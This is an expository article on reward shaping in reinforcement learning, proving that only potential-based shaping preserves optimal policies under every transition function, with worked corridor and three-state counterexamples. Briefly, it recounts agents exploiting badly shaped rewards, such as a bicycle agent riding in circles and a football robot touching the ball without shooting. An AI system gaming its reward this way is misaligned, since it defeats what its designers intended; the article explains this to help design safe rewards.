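# Reward transformations that preserve optimal policies under every transition function, and why potential shaping is necessary

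## Reward functions, optimal policies and the claim to be proved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The designer writes the reward as a numerical function. The best behaviour depends on that function and on how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Different reward functions can make the same behaviour best. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which changes to the reward preserve the best behaviour whatever the environment. If the change adds a further reward, that addition must be the discounted difference of some function of the state, because any other addition changes which behaviour is best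 in at least one environment.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a discount factor γ and a reward function R. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability T(s,a,s') that the agent arrives in state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s,a,s') is the number the agent receives for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

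A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An agent that follows it passes through a trajectory of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much. The discount factor is below 1 unless stated otherwise.

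Two functions measure how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows the policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The optimal V and Q are the highest values that any policy can reach, and a policy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest optimal Q. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, cite the standard result that every MDP has an optimal policy that does not randomise. An MDP may have several optimal policies, since actions can tie for the highest optimal Q.

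Suppose a corridor has four positions in a row, A, B, C and D, with a goal just beyond D, and a bicycle can move left or right. Every move has a reward of −1, except that the move from D into the goal has a reward of 100 and ends the ride. Moving left in A leaves the bicycle in A. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the goal gives optimal values of 100 for D, −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 for C, 79.1 for B and about 70.2 for A. Moving right is optimal in every position. At D, for example, moving left would be worth −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1, which is 20.9 less than moving right.

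### The bicycle that rode in circles

In larger problems of this kind, an agent that starts by acting at random may wander for a very long time before it receives its first reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, last updated in March 2025, trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 trained animals to perform complex behaviour through simple steps. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers, which the trainer rewards first for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, and then for picking them up. A trainer can keep adjusting the rewards while the dog learns, but Parr doubts that this is practical with robots and algorithms. The theory below concerns a reward that the designer specifies once.

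A fixed bonus can easily lead to unintended behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It had learned correctly, because the reward function favoured circling. The part of each circle that led towards the goal earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty.

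The corridor comes from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, and reproduces the problem without discounting (γ = 1). Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right short of the goal. Each such move now has a reward of 2 and a move to the left still has a reward of −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, which it can do forever. A direct ride from A to the goal earns 106 and then ends, so riding back and forth eventually earns more. In Parr's second example, which has the same structure, a football robot with a bonus for getting the ball may touch it repeatedly and never shoot.

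The remedy is to subtract the bonus when the agent moves back. Klassen assigns the four positions the heights 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in height to the reward for each move. Moves to the right still receive an extra 3, but moves to the left now have 3 subtracted, so a trip forth and back has a total reward of −2, as it did before any bonus was added. In the undiscounted case, Parr's general condition is that the added rewards must sum to zero along any path that returns to its starting state.

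### Potential shaping and why it is harmless

With discounting, the heights need a small correction. Let Φ, the potential, be any real-valued function of the state alone. Potential shaping adds to the reward the term

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

To see what this does to a return, take the first N steps of any trajectory and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

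The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. Each later pair of neighbouring brackets cancels in the same way, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). A potential on finitely many states is bounded, so with γ below 1 the term γᴺΦ(s_N) tends to 0 as N grows. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts.

Taking expectations gives, for every policy, every state and every action,

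shaped V(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

In a given state, Q falls by the same amount for all actions, so their ranking, including any ties, does not change. The table shows this for the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and Klassen's heights as the potential. The potential of the goal is 0 because the episode ends there after a finite number of steps, N, and the term γᴺΦ(goal) would otherwise depend on N.

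| State | Φ | Q, right | Q, left | Shaped Q, right | Shaped Q, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70.2 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 62.2 |
| B | 3 | 79.1 | 62.2 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| C | 6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 64.2 |
| D | 9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 91.0 | 70.1 |

At D, for example, the move into the goal now earns 100 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 91. The advantage of right over left is still 20.9.

Klassen proves the same result by a different route, through the Bellman equation, which expresses each optimal Q-value by those of the states that may come next:

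Q(s,a) = Σ T(s,a,s') [R(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a')],

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over actions a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the bracket add γΦ(s') and take it away again. The result is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) in the place of Q(s,a). Since this equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, Q − Φ must be the optimal Q of the shaped problem.

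Potential shaping lowers every policy's value in a state s by the same Φ(s), so it preserves the ordering of all policies, as well as the amount by which each falls short of the optimum. The cancellation does not depend on T. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) relies on the fact that potential shaping preserves this ordering under any dynamics and any distribution over starting states, so two rewards that differ by potential shaping remain equivalent in a different environment.

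Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can speed up or slow down learning. If Φ equals the optimal V, the shaped problem has optimal value zero in every state, and as Klassen remarks, learning becomes easy. Nobody knows the optimal V in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one grid world from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress per step, so Ng et al. used the potential Φ(s) = −d(s)/0.8, where d(s) is the distance from s to the goal in grid moves. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can waste a lot of the agent's time.

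Multiplying the reward function by a positive constant c also preserves the optimal policies, because it multiplies every policy's value by c and so leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

Adding the same bonus c to every transition is a case of potential shaping when γ is below 1. The potential is Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which gives γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ) = c. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the potential is −10 everywhere and all values rise by 10. The bonus has to apply to every transition, because if it stops at the goal, the agent has a reason to delay getting there. Without discounting, a constant bonus is not potential shaping, since a move from a state back to itself has a potential difference of zero for any Φ. In the undiscounted corridor, a bonus of 2 per move would give aimless riding a positive return.

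### The theorem of 1999

The idea that potential shaping preserves optimal policies predates its use in reinforcement learning. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method. His operations research paper, *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, looked for ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. Ng and his co-authors rediscovered the result for discounted problems and added a partial converse, which limits what other transformations can be guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

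*Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on feature selection, restates the theorem with its quantifiers in order. Slightly rephrased, the theorem starts by fixing the states S, the actions A, the discount factor γ and a shaping term F(s,a,s').

- Sufficiency: if there is a potential Φ with F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all s, a and s', then for every transition function T and every reward function R, each policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R. (The converse inclusion holds as well, as the proof above shows.)
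- Necessity: if there is no such Φ, then there exist a transition function T and a reward function R such that no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

For γ = 1, the theorem also requires an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and in which it receives no further reward. T must also be proper, meaning that every policy reaches that state with probability 1. The equation for F then has to hold only for transitions that start outside the absorbing state.

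The order of the quantifiers matters. F is chosen first, and the same F must then preserve the optimal policies for every transition function and every original reward R, so F cannot depend on R. Positive scaling is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, because multiplying R by c amounts to adding (c − 1)R, which changes with R.

The necessity half of the theorem states that for any non-potential F, there is at least one environment in which no optimal policy for the shaped problem is optimal for the original one. An agent that learns the shaped problem perfectly in that environment is certain to behave suboptimally in the original problem. This is a stronger result than showing that F changes the set of optimal policies, which would require only one policy to be lost or gained. But a non-potential F need not do harm in the environment that the designer actually has. The abstract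 of the 1999 paper states only that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies", and that this holds "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, whether an added reward changes the optimal policy can depend on the original rewards and the dynamics, which the opponent chooses. The bonus of 3 for moves to the right short of the goal is not a potential difference, yet with a prize of 100 at the goal, riding right remains optimal in all four positions. If the prize is 4, riding right is still optimal everywhere without the bonus. With the bonus, the bicycle at D does better to go back and forth between C and D for ever, which is worth (−1 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2, than to take the prize, which is worth 4. The dynamics matter too. If both actions always moved the bicycle to the right, no added reward could change its behaviour.

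Someone who knows the dynamics only needs an addition to be harmless under this T, and the class of such additions is larger than potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies of each given task, and the results for one known environment come later. A designer may also know only part of the dynamics, for instance that certain transitions cannot happen. The notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the 1999 converse assumes "complete" transition dynamics, and that *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) reaches a similar converse from weaker assumptions.

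The theorem also applies only to a fixed shaping function F. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) still presents the classical guarantee as one for fixed shaping signals with a potential that does not change over time, and observes that in current systems the shaping signal often changes while the agent is learning. For a fixed F, the proof of sufficiency needed only a cancelling sum. To prove necessity, one has to construct, for any F that is not a potential difference, transition dynamics and a reward function for which adding F changes which policies are optimal.

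## Proof by counterexample: any other added reward fails somewhere

Suppose a designer chooses a shaping term F, and an opponent who has seen F then picks the transition function and the original reward. The opponent wins if no policy that is optimal for the shaped reward is optimal for the original one. The opponent cannot win if F is potential shaping. The 1999 argument proves the necessity half of the theorem by showing how the opponent can win against every other F.

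Lu and colleagues reproduce the argument as part of a theorem about games with several players. Only one player's actions have any effect in their example, so it also works for a single agent. They assume that F depends only on the states s and s', but the designer may choose any F(s,a,s'), so a full proof must first handle the case where F depends on the action.

### Two actions that lead to the same state

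Suppose F(s,a,s') > F(s,b,s') for some states s and s' and actions a and b. Consider a transition function under which every action in s leads to s' with certainty. What happens afterwards is the same for every action, so the best choice in s depends only on the immediate reward. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Adding F makes a better than b in s, so a policy that takes b there is no longer optimal. Jenner and colleagues use this argument to prove that F cannot depend on the action if it preserves optimal policies under every transition function.

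The set of optimal policies has changed, but the opponent has not yet won the contest as defined above, because an agent that learns the shaped problem will take a, which is still optimal in the original problem. The opponent then adds a reward of δ/2 to the original problem for taking b in s. This makes b the only optimal action in s before shaping. After shaping, a is still worth δ − δ/2 = δ/2 more than b, so no optimal policy takes b in s.

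For instance, suppose a robot can open a door with either arm, and the original reward includes 0.5 for using the right arm because that saves energy. If a designer adds a bonus of 1 for opening the door with the left arm, the robot will use the left arm instead.

Any F that depends on the action thus loses. From here on F can be written F(s,s').

### The only candidate for a potential

Fixing a reference state lets us show that F is not potential shaping by ruling out one potential instead of infinitely many. We choose any state, call it s₃, and subtract the number F(s₃,s₃) from F for every transition, so that the new F(s₃,s₃) is 0. A constant bonus is itself potential shaping, so the subtraction changes neither the optimal policies nor whether F is potential shaping.

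Now suppose that some potential Φ does fit, so that F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all s and s'. For the step from s₃ to itself this gives 0 = (γ − 1)Φ(s₃), so Φ(s₃) must be 0. For the step from any state s to s₃ it then gives F(s,s₃) = −Φ(s), or

Φ(s) = −F(s,s₃).

No other potential can fit. It remains to check whether this one does. For a pair of states s₁ and s₂, the mismatch between F and the shaping that Φ would produce is

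Δ = F(s₁,s₂) − [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃) − F(s₁,s₃).

If Δ is zero for all pairs, F is potential shaping and the designer has found the potential, so any F that is not potential shaping has a nonzero Δ for at least one pair. Δ is always zero when s₂ is the reference state, which leaves n² − n pairs to check in a problem with n states.

The mismatch Δ is the shaping reward the agent gains by going from s₁ to s₃ through s₂ instead of directly. The detour gives F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃), while the direct route gives F(s₁,s₃). If F were a potential difference, both routes would give −Φ(s₁), so Δ would be zero.

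Because the direct route is one step shorter, F(s₃,s₃) must be zero, a condition that Lu and colleagues don't state. If the designer adds 1 to every transition and nobody subtracts the constant, then with γ = 0.9 the formula gives Δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, although the bonus changes no preference. The formula omits the bonus of 1 that an agent on the direct route earns while it waits in s₃ for one step. Jenner and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two routes of two steps each, and they call the difference the curl, after the corresponding quantity for vector fields.

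### Half the mismatch reverses the preference

Take a pair with Δ different from zero, and assume for now that s₁, s₂ and s₃ are three different states. The opponent chooses these dynamics:

- In s₁ one action leads to s₃, and all other actions lead to s₂.
- In s₂ every action leads to s₃.
- In s₃ every action leads back to s₃.

All these transitions happen with certainty, so the agent's only decision is in s₁, between the direct route and the detour. The opponent gives the direct transition from s₁ to s₃ an original reward of Δ/2 and sets every other original reward to zero.

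| Route from s₁ | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to s₃ | Δ/2 | F(s₁,s₃) + Δ/2 |
| Through s₂ | 0 | F(s₁,s₃) + Δ |

The last entry is F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃), rewritten using the definition of Δ. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original problem and worse by Δ/2 in the shaped one. If Δ is negative, the detour is better in the original problem and the direct route is better in the shaped one. Either way, each problem has a single best choice in s₁ and the two choices differ, so no policy is optimal in both problems.

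For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the designer adds a reward of 1 for moving from s₁ to s₂ and nothing for any other transition. F(s₃,s₃) is already zero, the candidate potential is zero in every state, and Δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1. The opponent puts an original reward of 0.5 on the direct route. That route is worth 0.5 with or without the bonus, but the bonus raises the value of the detour from 0 to 1. An agent that learns the shaped problem perfectly therefore takes the detour and gets 0 in the original problem, where it could have had 0.5.

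The opponent can choose from a range of original rewards. If the direct route has an original reward of d, it is ahead of the detour by d before shaping and by d − Δ afterwards. The bonus therefore reverses the ranking whenever d lies strictly between 0 and Δ, and Δ/2 is the midpoint of that range. At d = 0 the bonus breaks a tie, and at d = Δ it creates one. Outside the range, the better route stays the same. With d = 2 in the numerical example, the direct route is worth 2 and the detour 1 after shaping, so the agent still takes the direct route.

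### Charging for the way out

The bonus of 1 misleads the agent because nothing later cancels it. A potential of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in s₂ and zero elsewhere fixes this. The move from s₁ to s₂ then adds 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, as the designer intended, and the move from s₂ to s₃ subtracts 1.11. Because the subtraction comes one step later, its discounted value from s₁ is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which cancels the bonus. The detour is again worth 0 and the direct route 0.5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise explains that, in potential shaping, each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added.

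With this repair, the designer can no longer reward just one transition. Entering s₂ from any state with zero potential now adds a reward of 1, and each step the agent waits in s₂ adds a reward of −0.11.

The size of the penalty for leaving a state matters too. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes skip the discount and add Φ(s') − Φ(s). The mismatch is then (1 − γ)[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₃)]. With a potential of 1 in s₂, zero elsewhere and γ = 0.9, the agent receives 1 on entering s₂ and loses 1 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9, so the detour still gains 0.1. If the original reward favors the direct route by 0.05, the added reward therefore makes the detour better. The gain is small here because the agent passes through s₂ only once.

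### When two of the three states coincide

The pair with a mismatch may repeat a state or include s₃, and in a problem with only two states it must. As noted above, Δ is always zero when s₂ = s₃, so that case never arises. The cases s₁ = s₂ and s₁ = s₃ do arise, and the three-state environment does not cover them because a single state would have to follow two different rules. Lu and colleagues do not discuss these cases. An original reward of Δ/2 still works in both, but the opponent has to offer the agent a different choice.

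**Staying against leaving (s₁ = s₂).** Here F has the wrong value for the step from s₁ to itself, and the mismatch becomes Δ = F(s₁,s₁) − (1 − γ)F(s₁,s₃). The opponent lets the agent either stay in s₁ or leave for s₃, from which there is no return, and puts the original reward of Δ/2 on leaving. The agent faces the same decision every time it finds itself in s₁, so it is enough to compare leaving at once with staying for ever. In the original problem these are worth Δ/2 and 0. In the shaped problem leaving is worth F(s₁,s₃) + Δ/2, and staying for ever is worth

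F(s₁,s₁)/(1 − γ) = F(s₁,s₃) + Δ/(1 − γ).

Since Δ/(1 − γ) is larger in size than Δ/2 and has the same sign, the preference reverses.

Omitting the discount can do more damage than the gain of 0.1 suggests. Suppose s₁ has a potential of 1 and s₃ a potential of zero. Without the discount, the added reward is 0 for staying in s₁ and −1 for leaving. An agent that could earn an original reward of 0.9 by leaving will therefore stay forever. The mismatch is again only 0.1 per step, but its discounted sum over an endless stay is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the full difference in potential.

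**Cycling against staying (s₁ = s₃).** The mismatch is now Δ = F(s₃,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃), the shaping reward the agent collects on a round trip from s₃ to s₂ and back. The opponent can no longer trap the agent in s₃, so it lets the agent either stay there or move to s₂, where every action leads back to s₃. It gives a reward of Δ/2 for each step of staying. Staying forever is worth Δ/(2(1 − γ)) in both problems, because F(s₃,s₃) is zero. Cycling forever is worth 0 originally and Δ/(1 − γ²) after shaping, since each two-step round trip adds Δ. The shaped value of cycling is 2/(1 + γ) times the value of staying, and this factor is greater than 1 when γ < 1, so the preference reverses again.

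In the next table, γ = 0.9 and the designer's only shaping is a single bonus of 1. In each row, Δ is 1 and the opponent's original reward is 0.5.

| Bonus of 1 for | Alternatives | Original values | Shaped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving from s₁ to s₂ | direct / through s₂ | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 1 |
| staying in s₁ | leave / stay for ever | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 10 |
| moving from s₃ to s₂ | stay / cycle for ever | 5 / 0 | 5 / 5.26 |

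Without discounting, a harmless F must add up to zero around every cycle, but the last row does not imply that this holds with discounting. When rewards are discounted, as Bahrpeyma points out, single transitions around a cycle may carry shaping rewards, even positive ones, and looping gains nothing because the discounted shaping total is the same for every policy. Suppose F is potential shaping, γ = 0.9, and a state has a potential of 5. A two-step round trip from that state brings (0.81 − 1) × 5 = −0.95 in shaping. Staying there for two steps brings −0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5, which is also −0.95. The round trip's shaping total is not zero, but the agent gains nothing by choosing it over staying. In the proof, the total around s₃ has to be zero only because s₃ is the reference state, with a potential of zero.

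For γ = 1 the theorem requires that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, so the opponent may not let the agent avoid one forever by staying in a state or cycling. The absorbing state then serves as s₃. The case s₁ = s₃ does not arise, because the formula for F need not hold for transitions out of the absorbing state. For s₁ = s₂ the opponent can offer an action that keeps the agent in s₁ with probability ½ and otherwise takes it to s₃. An agent that always chooses this action stays one extra step on average and collects F(s₁,s₃) + Δ in expected shaping. Leaving at once, by an action with an original reward of Δ/2, yields F(s₁,s₃) + Δ/2, so the shaping reverses the original preference. The same construction works for two actions that both lead from a state back to itself and differ in F.

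### What the opponent needs

The counterexample requires an agent with at least two actions. With only one action, there is only one policy, which is optimal for any reward, so adding any F leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues restate the theorem for any set of actions, so strictly speaking, the necessity half of their version needs an exception for the single-action case.

The opponent also has to be free to choose the original reward after seeing F, because the reversal depends on a reward between 0 and Δ in the right place. A designer who knew that the direct route was always worth at least 2 could safely add a bonus of 1 for the move from s₁ to s₂ in the three-state environment. If the original reward had to be zero, F could at most break ties. Jenner and colleagues show that this case is still a complete test of whether F preserves the exact set of optimal policies: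 F preserves it if and only if, with F as the only reward, every policy is optimal in every environment that the designer regards as possible. The theorem makes the stronger claim that every policy learned from the shaped reward is suboptimal in the original problem. To prove this, the opponent needs the original reward of Δ/2, because all policies are equally good when the original reward is zero.

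The proof gives a harmful environment for each F, but different shaping terms may need different environments. For example, a bonus for moving from s₃ to s₂ changes nothing in the three-state environment, because that move never occurs there. The counterexample for this bonus has to use the environment with a cycle.

The construction's strongest requirement concerns the dynamics. F determines which states have a mismatch, and the opponent must be able to connect those states at will. In the bicycle's corridor, if the goal is the reference state and moves that the corridor does not allow earn no bonus, the bonus of 3 gives the move from C to D a mismatch of Δ = 3. To exploit this mismatch as described above, the opponent would let the bicycle choose at C between jumping straight to the goal, for an original reward of 1.5, and going through D, which earns nothing in the original problem and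 3 with the bonus. A designer who knows that the environment is a corridor can reject this counterexample because the jump is impossible. But the bonus is still unsafe, because with a prize of 4 at the goal the bicycle rides back and forth between C and D using only moves that the corridor allows.

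## Structural proof: how much uncertainty about the dynamics is needed

The bonus for moving right harmed the bicycle without any impossible jump. Similarly, Jenner and colleagues prove that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even if the designer can rule out most transitions, provided that the agent may be able to choose among the rest. Their proof assumes that F is harmless and derives the potential from that, rather than building a special environment for each faulty F.

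### Transition graphs

In a gridworld, a standard test problem, an agent moves between neighbouring cells. A designer may know this and be unsure only where the walls are or whether moves sometimes go wrong. The 1999 proof does not settle which reward terms this designer can add without changing the optimal policies, because it relies on transition functions that move the agent directly between distant cells.

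A transition graph records this kind of partial knowledge. It lists the transitions (s,a,s') that the designer regards as possible, without their probabilities. An MDP is compatible with the graph if every unlisted transition has probability zero. A listed transition may also have probability zero. Every state needs at least one outgoing transition, so a terminal state gets a transition to itself.

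Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a two-by-two gridworld. Their graph excludes moves in either direction between the two left cells, upward moves on the right, and diagonal moves, which would amount to teleporting. A version with an additional wall is compatible with this graph, and so is one in which the agent cannot stay in place. The full gridworld without walls is incompatible because it allows moves that the graph excludes.

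Four cells make 16 ordered pairs, including each cell paired with itself, and the graph allows nine of them. F needs values only for those nine, since the other moves are impossible. A potential has four values, one per cell. If all 16 pairs were possible, an F that depends only on the two states would have to meet 16 − 4 = 12 conditions to be potential shaping, which is the n² − n of the earlier proof. Here it has to meet 9 − 4 = 5. The designer's knowledge removes seven conditions, and the theorem below shows that none of the other five can be dropped.

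### Starting from a reward of zero

We call F harmless on a graph if, for every reward R, R and R + F have the same optimal policies in every compatible MDP. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under a harmless F alone. All policies therefore earn the same expected return from F, say C.

Conversely, if every policy earns C from F, then adding F to any R raises every policy's return by C and leaves the policy ordering unchanged. So an F that preserves the optimal policies in every compatible MDP, for every R, also preserves the ranking of all the other policies.

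The equivalence lets us study F without the original reward. In every state the agent can reach, all available actions must have the same optimal Q-value under F.

On any graph, a harmful F can leave no policy optimal for both R and R + F, as in the 1999 theorem. Suppose two policies earn different returns from F in some compatible MDP, and let the opponent choose R = −F/2, so that R + F = F/2. The policies optimal for R earn the least from F and those optimal for R + F earn the most, so no policy is optimal for both. In the corridor, this R is −1.5 for each move to the right short of the goal, and adding the bonus of 3 makes the reward 1.5. The reward of Δ/2 in the three-state counterexample reverses the preference in the same way.

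### Any two trajectories must earn the same

The next step requires that the agent can have some control over which state comes next. A transition graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever two different states s' and s'' can follow s, one action in s can lead to s' and a different action can lead to s''. The opponent can then choose dynamics that let the agent decide between s' and s''. A gridworld has distinguishing actions if each direction has its own action.

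Let σ and τ be two infinite trajectories that start in the same state s₀ and use only possible transitions. The opponent chooses dynamics under which the right action makes each step of σ and τ certain. If σ and τ take the same action in the same state but move to different states, the opponent switches one trajectory to a different action. The switch does not change what that trajectory earns, because a harmless F cannot depend on the action. The earlier proof of this, which used two actions that lead to the same state, works for any two such actions on the graph.

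Every action is optimal under F, including the one that takes the agent from s₀ to s₁ along σ. With V for the optimal value under F, this gives

V(s₀) = F(s₀,s₁) + γV(s₁).

The same equation holds for s₁, s₂ and every later state along σ. After N steps, V(s₀) equals the discounted sum of F over those steps plus γᴺV(s_N), and the last term tends to zero as N grows. So V(s₀) is the return of σ under F. By the same reasoning it is also the return of τ, so the two returns are equal. Jenner and colleagues call an F with this property conservative, after forces such as gravity, for which the work done between two points does not depend on the path.

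The bonus of 3 in the corridor fails this test. From C, a direct ride to the goal collects the bonus once and earns 3. Riding back and forth between C and D forever earns 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8.

A conservative F is always potential shaping. Let Φ(s) be minus the return that all trajectories from s have in common. Take any possible transition from s to s' and continue from s' along any trajectory. The return from s is F(s,s') plus γ times the return from s', so

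−Φ(s) = F(s,s') − γΦ(s'),

which rearranges to F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The candidate from the earlier proof, Φ(s) = −F(s,s₃), is the same potential, calculated from the trajectory that goes straight to the reference state s₃ and stays there. In a gridworld most cells have no such direct step, but any other trajectory will do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a matching result about changes of reward: the returns of all trajectories from s shift by a constant k exactly when the change is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −k.

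The published proof of the theorem has a gap where the opponent chooses the dynamics. Together, σ and τ may visit a state several times and leave it for three different next states. If the agent has only two actions in that state, the opponent can make only two of the three steps certain. Distinguishing actions do not rule out this case, because they concern only two next states at a time.

The theorem still holds because the opponent can vary one state at a time. Suppose every state has a default next state, and let Φ(s) be minus the discounted sum of F along the default trajectory from s. Then F equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for default transitions. For any other possible transition from s to s', the opponent gives the agent one action in s that leads to the default and another that leads to s'. In every other state, some action leads to the default. Both actions in s must be equally good under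 F, so F(s,s') − γΦ(s') = −Φ(s), which is the same formula as for default transitions.

The necessity result does not always require uncertainty about the dynamics. If each action in each state has exactly one possible outcome, as in the corridor, only one transition function is compatible with the graph. Reaching different next states from the same state then requires different actions, so the graph has distinguishing actions and the theorem applies. A designer who knows the corridor perfectly, but doesn't know the original reward or where the bicycle starts, can safely add only potential shaping to the moves that can occur. Knowing the dynamics only lets the designer assign any number to moves that cannot occur.

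### Potentials on infinitely many states

The MDPs so far have had finitely many states, so every potential is bounded. With infinitely many states, the theorem covers only bounded potentials, and Bahrpeyma also assumes bounded potentials for tasks that never end. A variant of an example by Jenner and colleagues shows why this restriction is needed.

The states are the integers. From 0 the agent can step to 1 or to −1, and after that it can only move further in the same direction. Let F be 1 for the step from 0 to 1 and zero for all other steps. This F has a potential, which is zero at 0 and at all negative numbers, and γ⁻ⁿ at each positive n. The step from 0 to 1 then adds γ × 1/γ = 1, and each later step adds zero.

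But F can change which action is optimal. Going right earns 1 from F and going left earns nothing, so if the original reward favours going left by 0.5, adding F makes the agent go right. With γ = 0.9, the potential is about 2.9 at state 10 and about 37,600 at state 100. It grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays at 1 when it should go to 0.

The potential that the proof constructs can't grow like this. If |F| ≤ C everywhere, then every return from F has absolute value at most C/(1 − γ), and so does Φ. For C = 1 and γ = 0.9 this bound is 10, and the constant bonus of 1 reaches it with a potential of −10.

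On the integers, at most one route leads from any state to any other, so comparing finite routes with the same start and end would not have revealed the problem. Jenner and colleagues prove that comparing finite routes of equal length with the same start and end is enough if some state has a transition to itself and the agent can reach every other state from it within a fixed number of steps.

### The discounted curl

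An even more local test compares routes of only two steps. Suppose the agent can go from s₀ to s₂ either through s₁ or through another state t. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond, and define its curl as the difference between what the two routes earn:

[F(s₀,s₁) + γF(s₁,s₂)] − [F(s₀,t) + γF(t,s₂)].

If F is potential shaping, both brackets equal γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) and the curl is zero.

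The mismatch Δ in the three-state counterexample is the curl of one such pair. One route goes from s₁ through s₂ to s₃, and the other goes from s₁ directly to s₃ and stays there for a step. The curl is

F(s₁,s₂) + γF(s₂,s₃) − F(s₁,s₃) − γF(s₃,s₃),

which is Δ once F(s₃,s₃) is zero. Thanks to the last term, nobody has to subtract F(s₃,s₃) from every reward first.

If the curl is zero for every diamond and the graph is diamond-complete, then F is conservative. Diamond-complete means that any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common state in one more step. The proof fills the space between two infinite trajectories, σ and τ, with diamonds. By diamond-completeness, the two states reached by their first steps can both lead to a common state m in one more step. After the first step on σ, the agent can continue along σ or go to m, and these two continuations can again meet one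 step later. The same holds for τ. The first layer has one diamond, the second has two, and so on.

Adding up the discounted curls of all the diamonds cancels most rewards on the edges that neighbouring diamonds share. After N layers, the sum contains only the difference between what σ and τ earn in their first N steps and a boundary term of 2N rewards multiplied by γᴺ. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.9, the boundary term is below 0.006 after 100 layers, and it tends to zero as N grows. So if all curls are zero, σ and τ earn the same.

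In the corridor, the test detects the bonus of 3 for moves to the right. Going from B to C and back earns a bonus of 3, while going from B to A and back earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the curl is 0.3. But the corridor is not diamond-complete, and some harmful bonuses have zero curl there. Suppose the designer adds 1 for the move from D into the goal. From D, the bicycle can move into the goal, where it stays, or back to C, which is more than one move from the goal. Every two-step route that includes the move into the goal is therefore the only two-step route between its ends, so the test has nothing to compare it with. If the original reward is −0.5 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move, the bicycle should stay out of the goal. With the bonus, entering earns 0.5, so the bicycle should enter.

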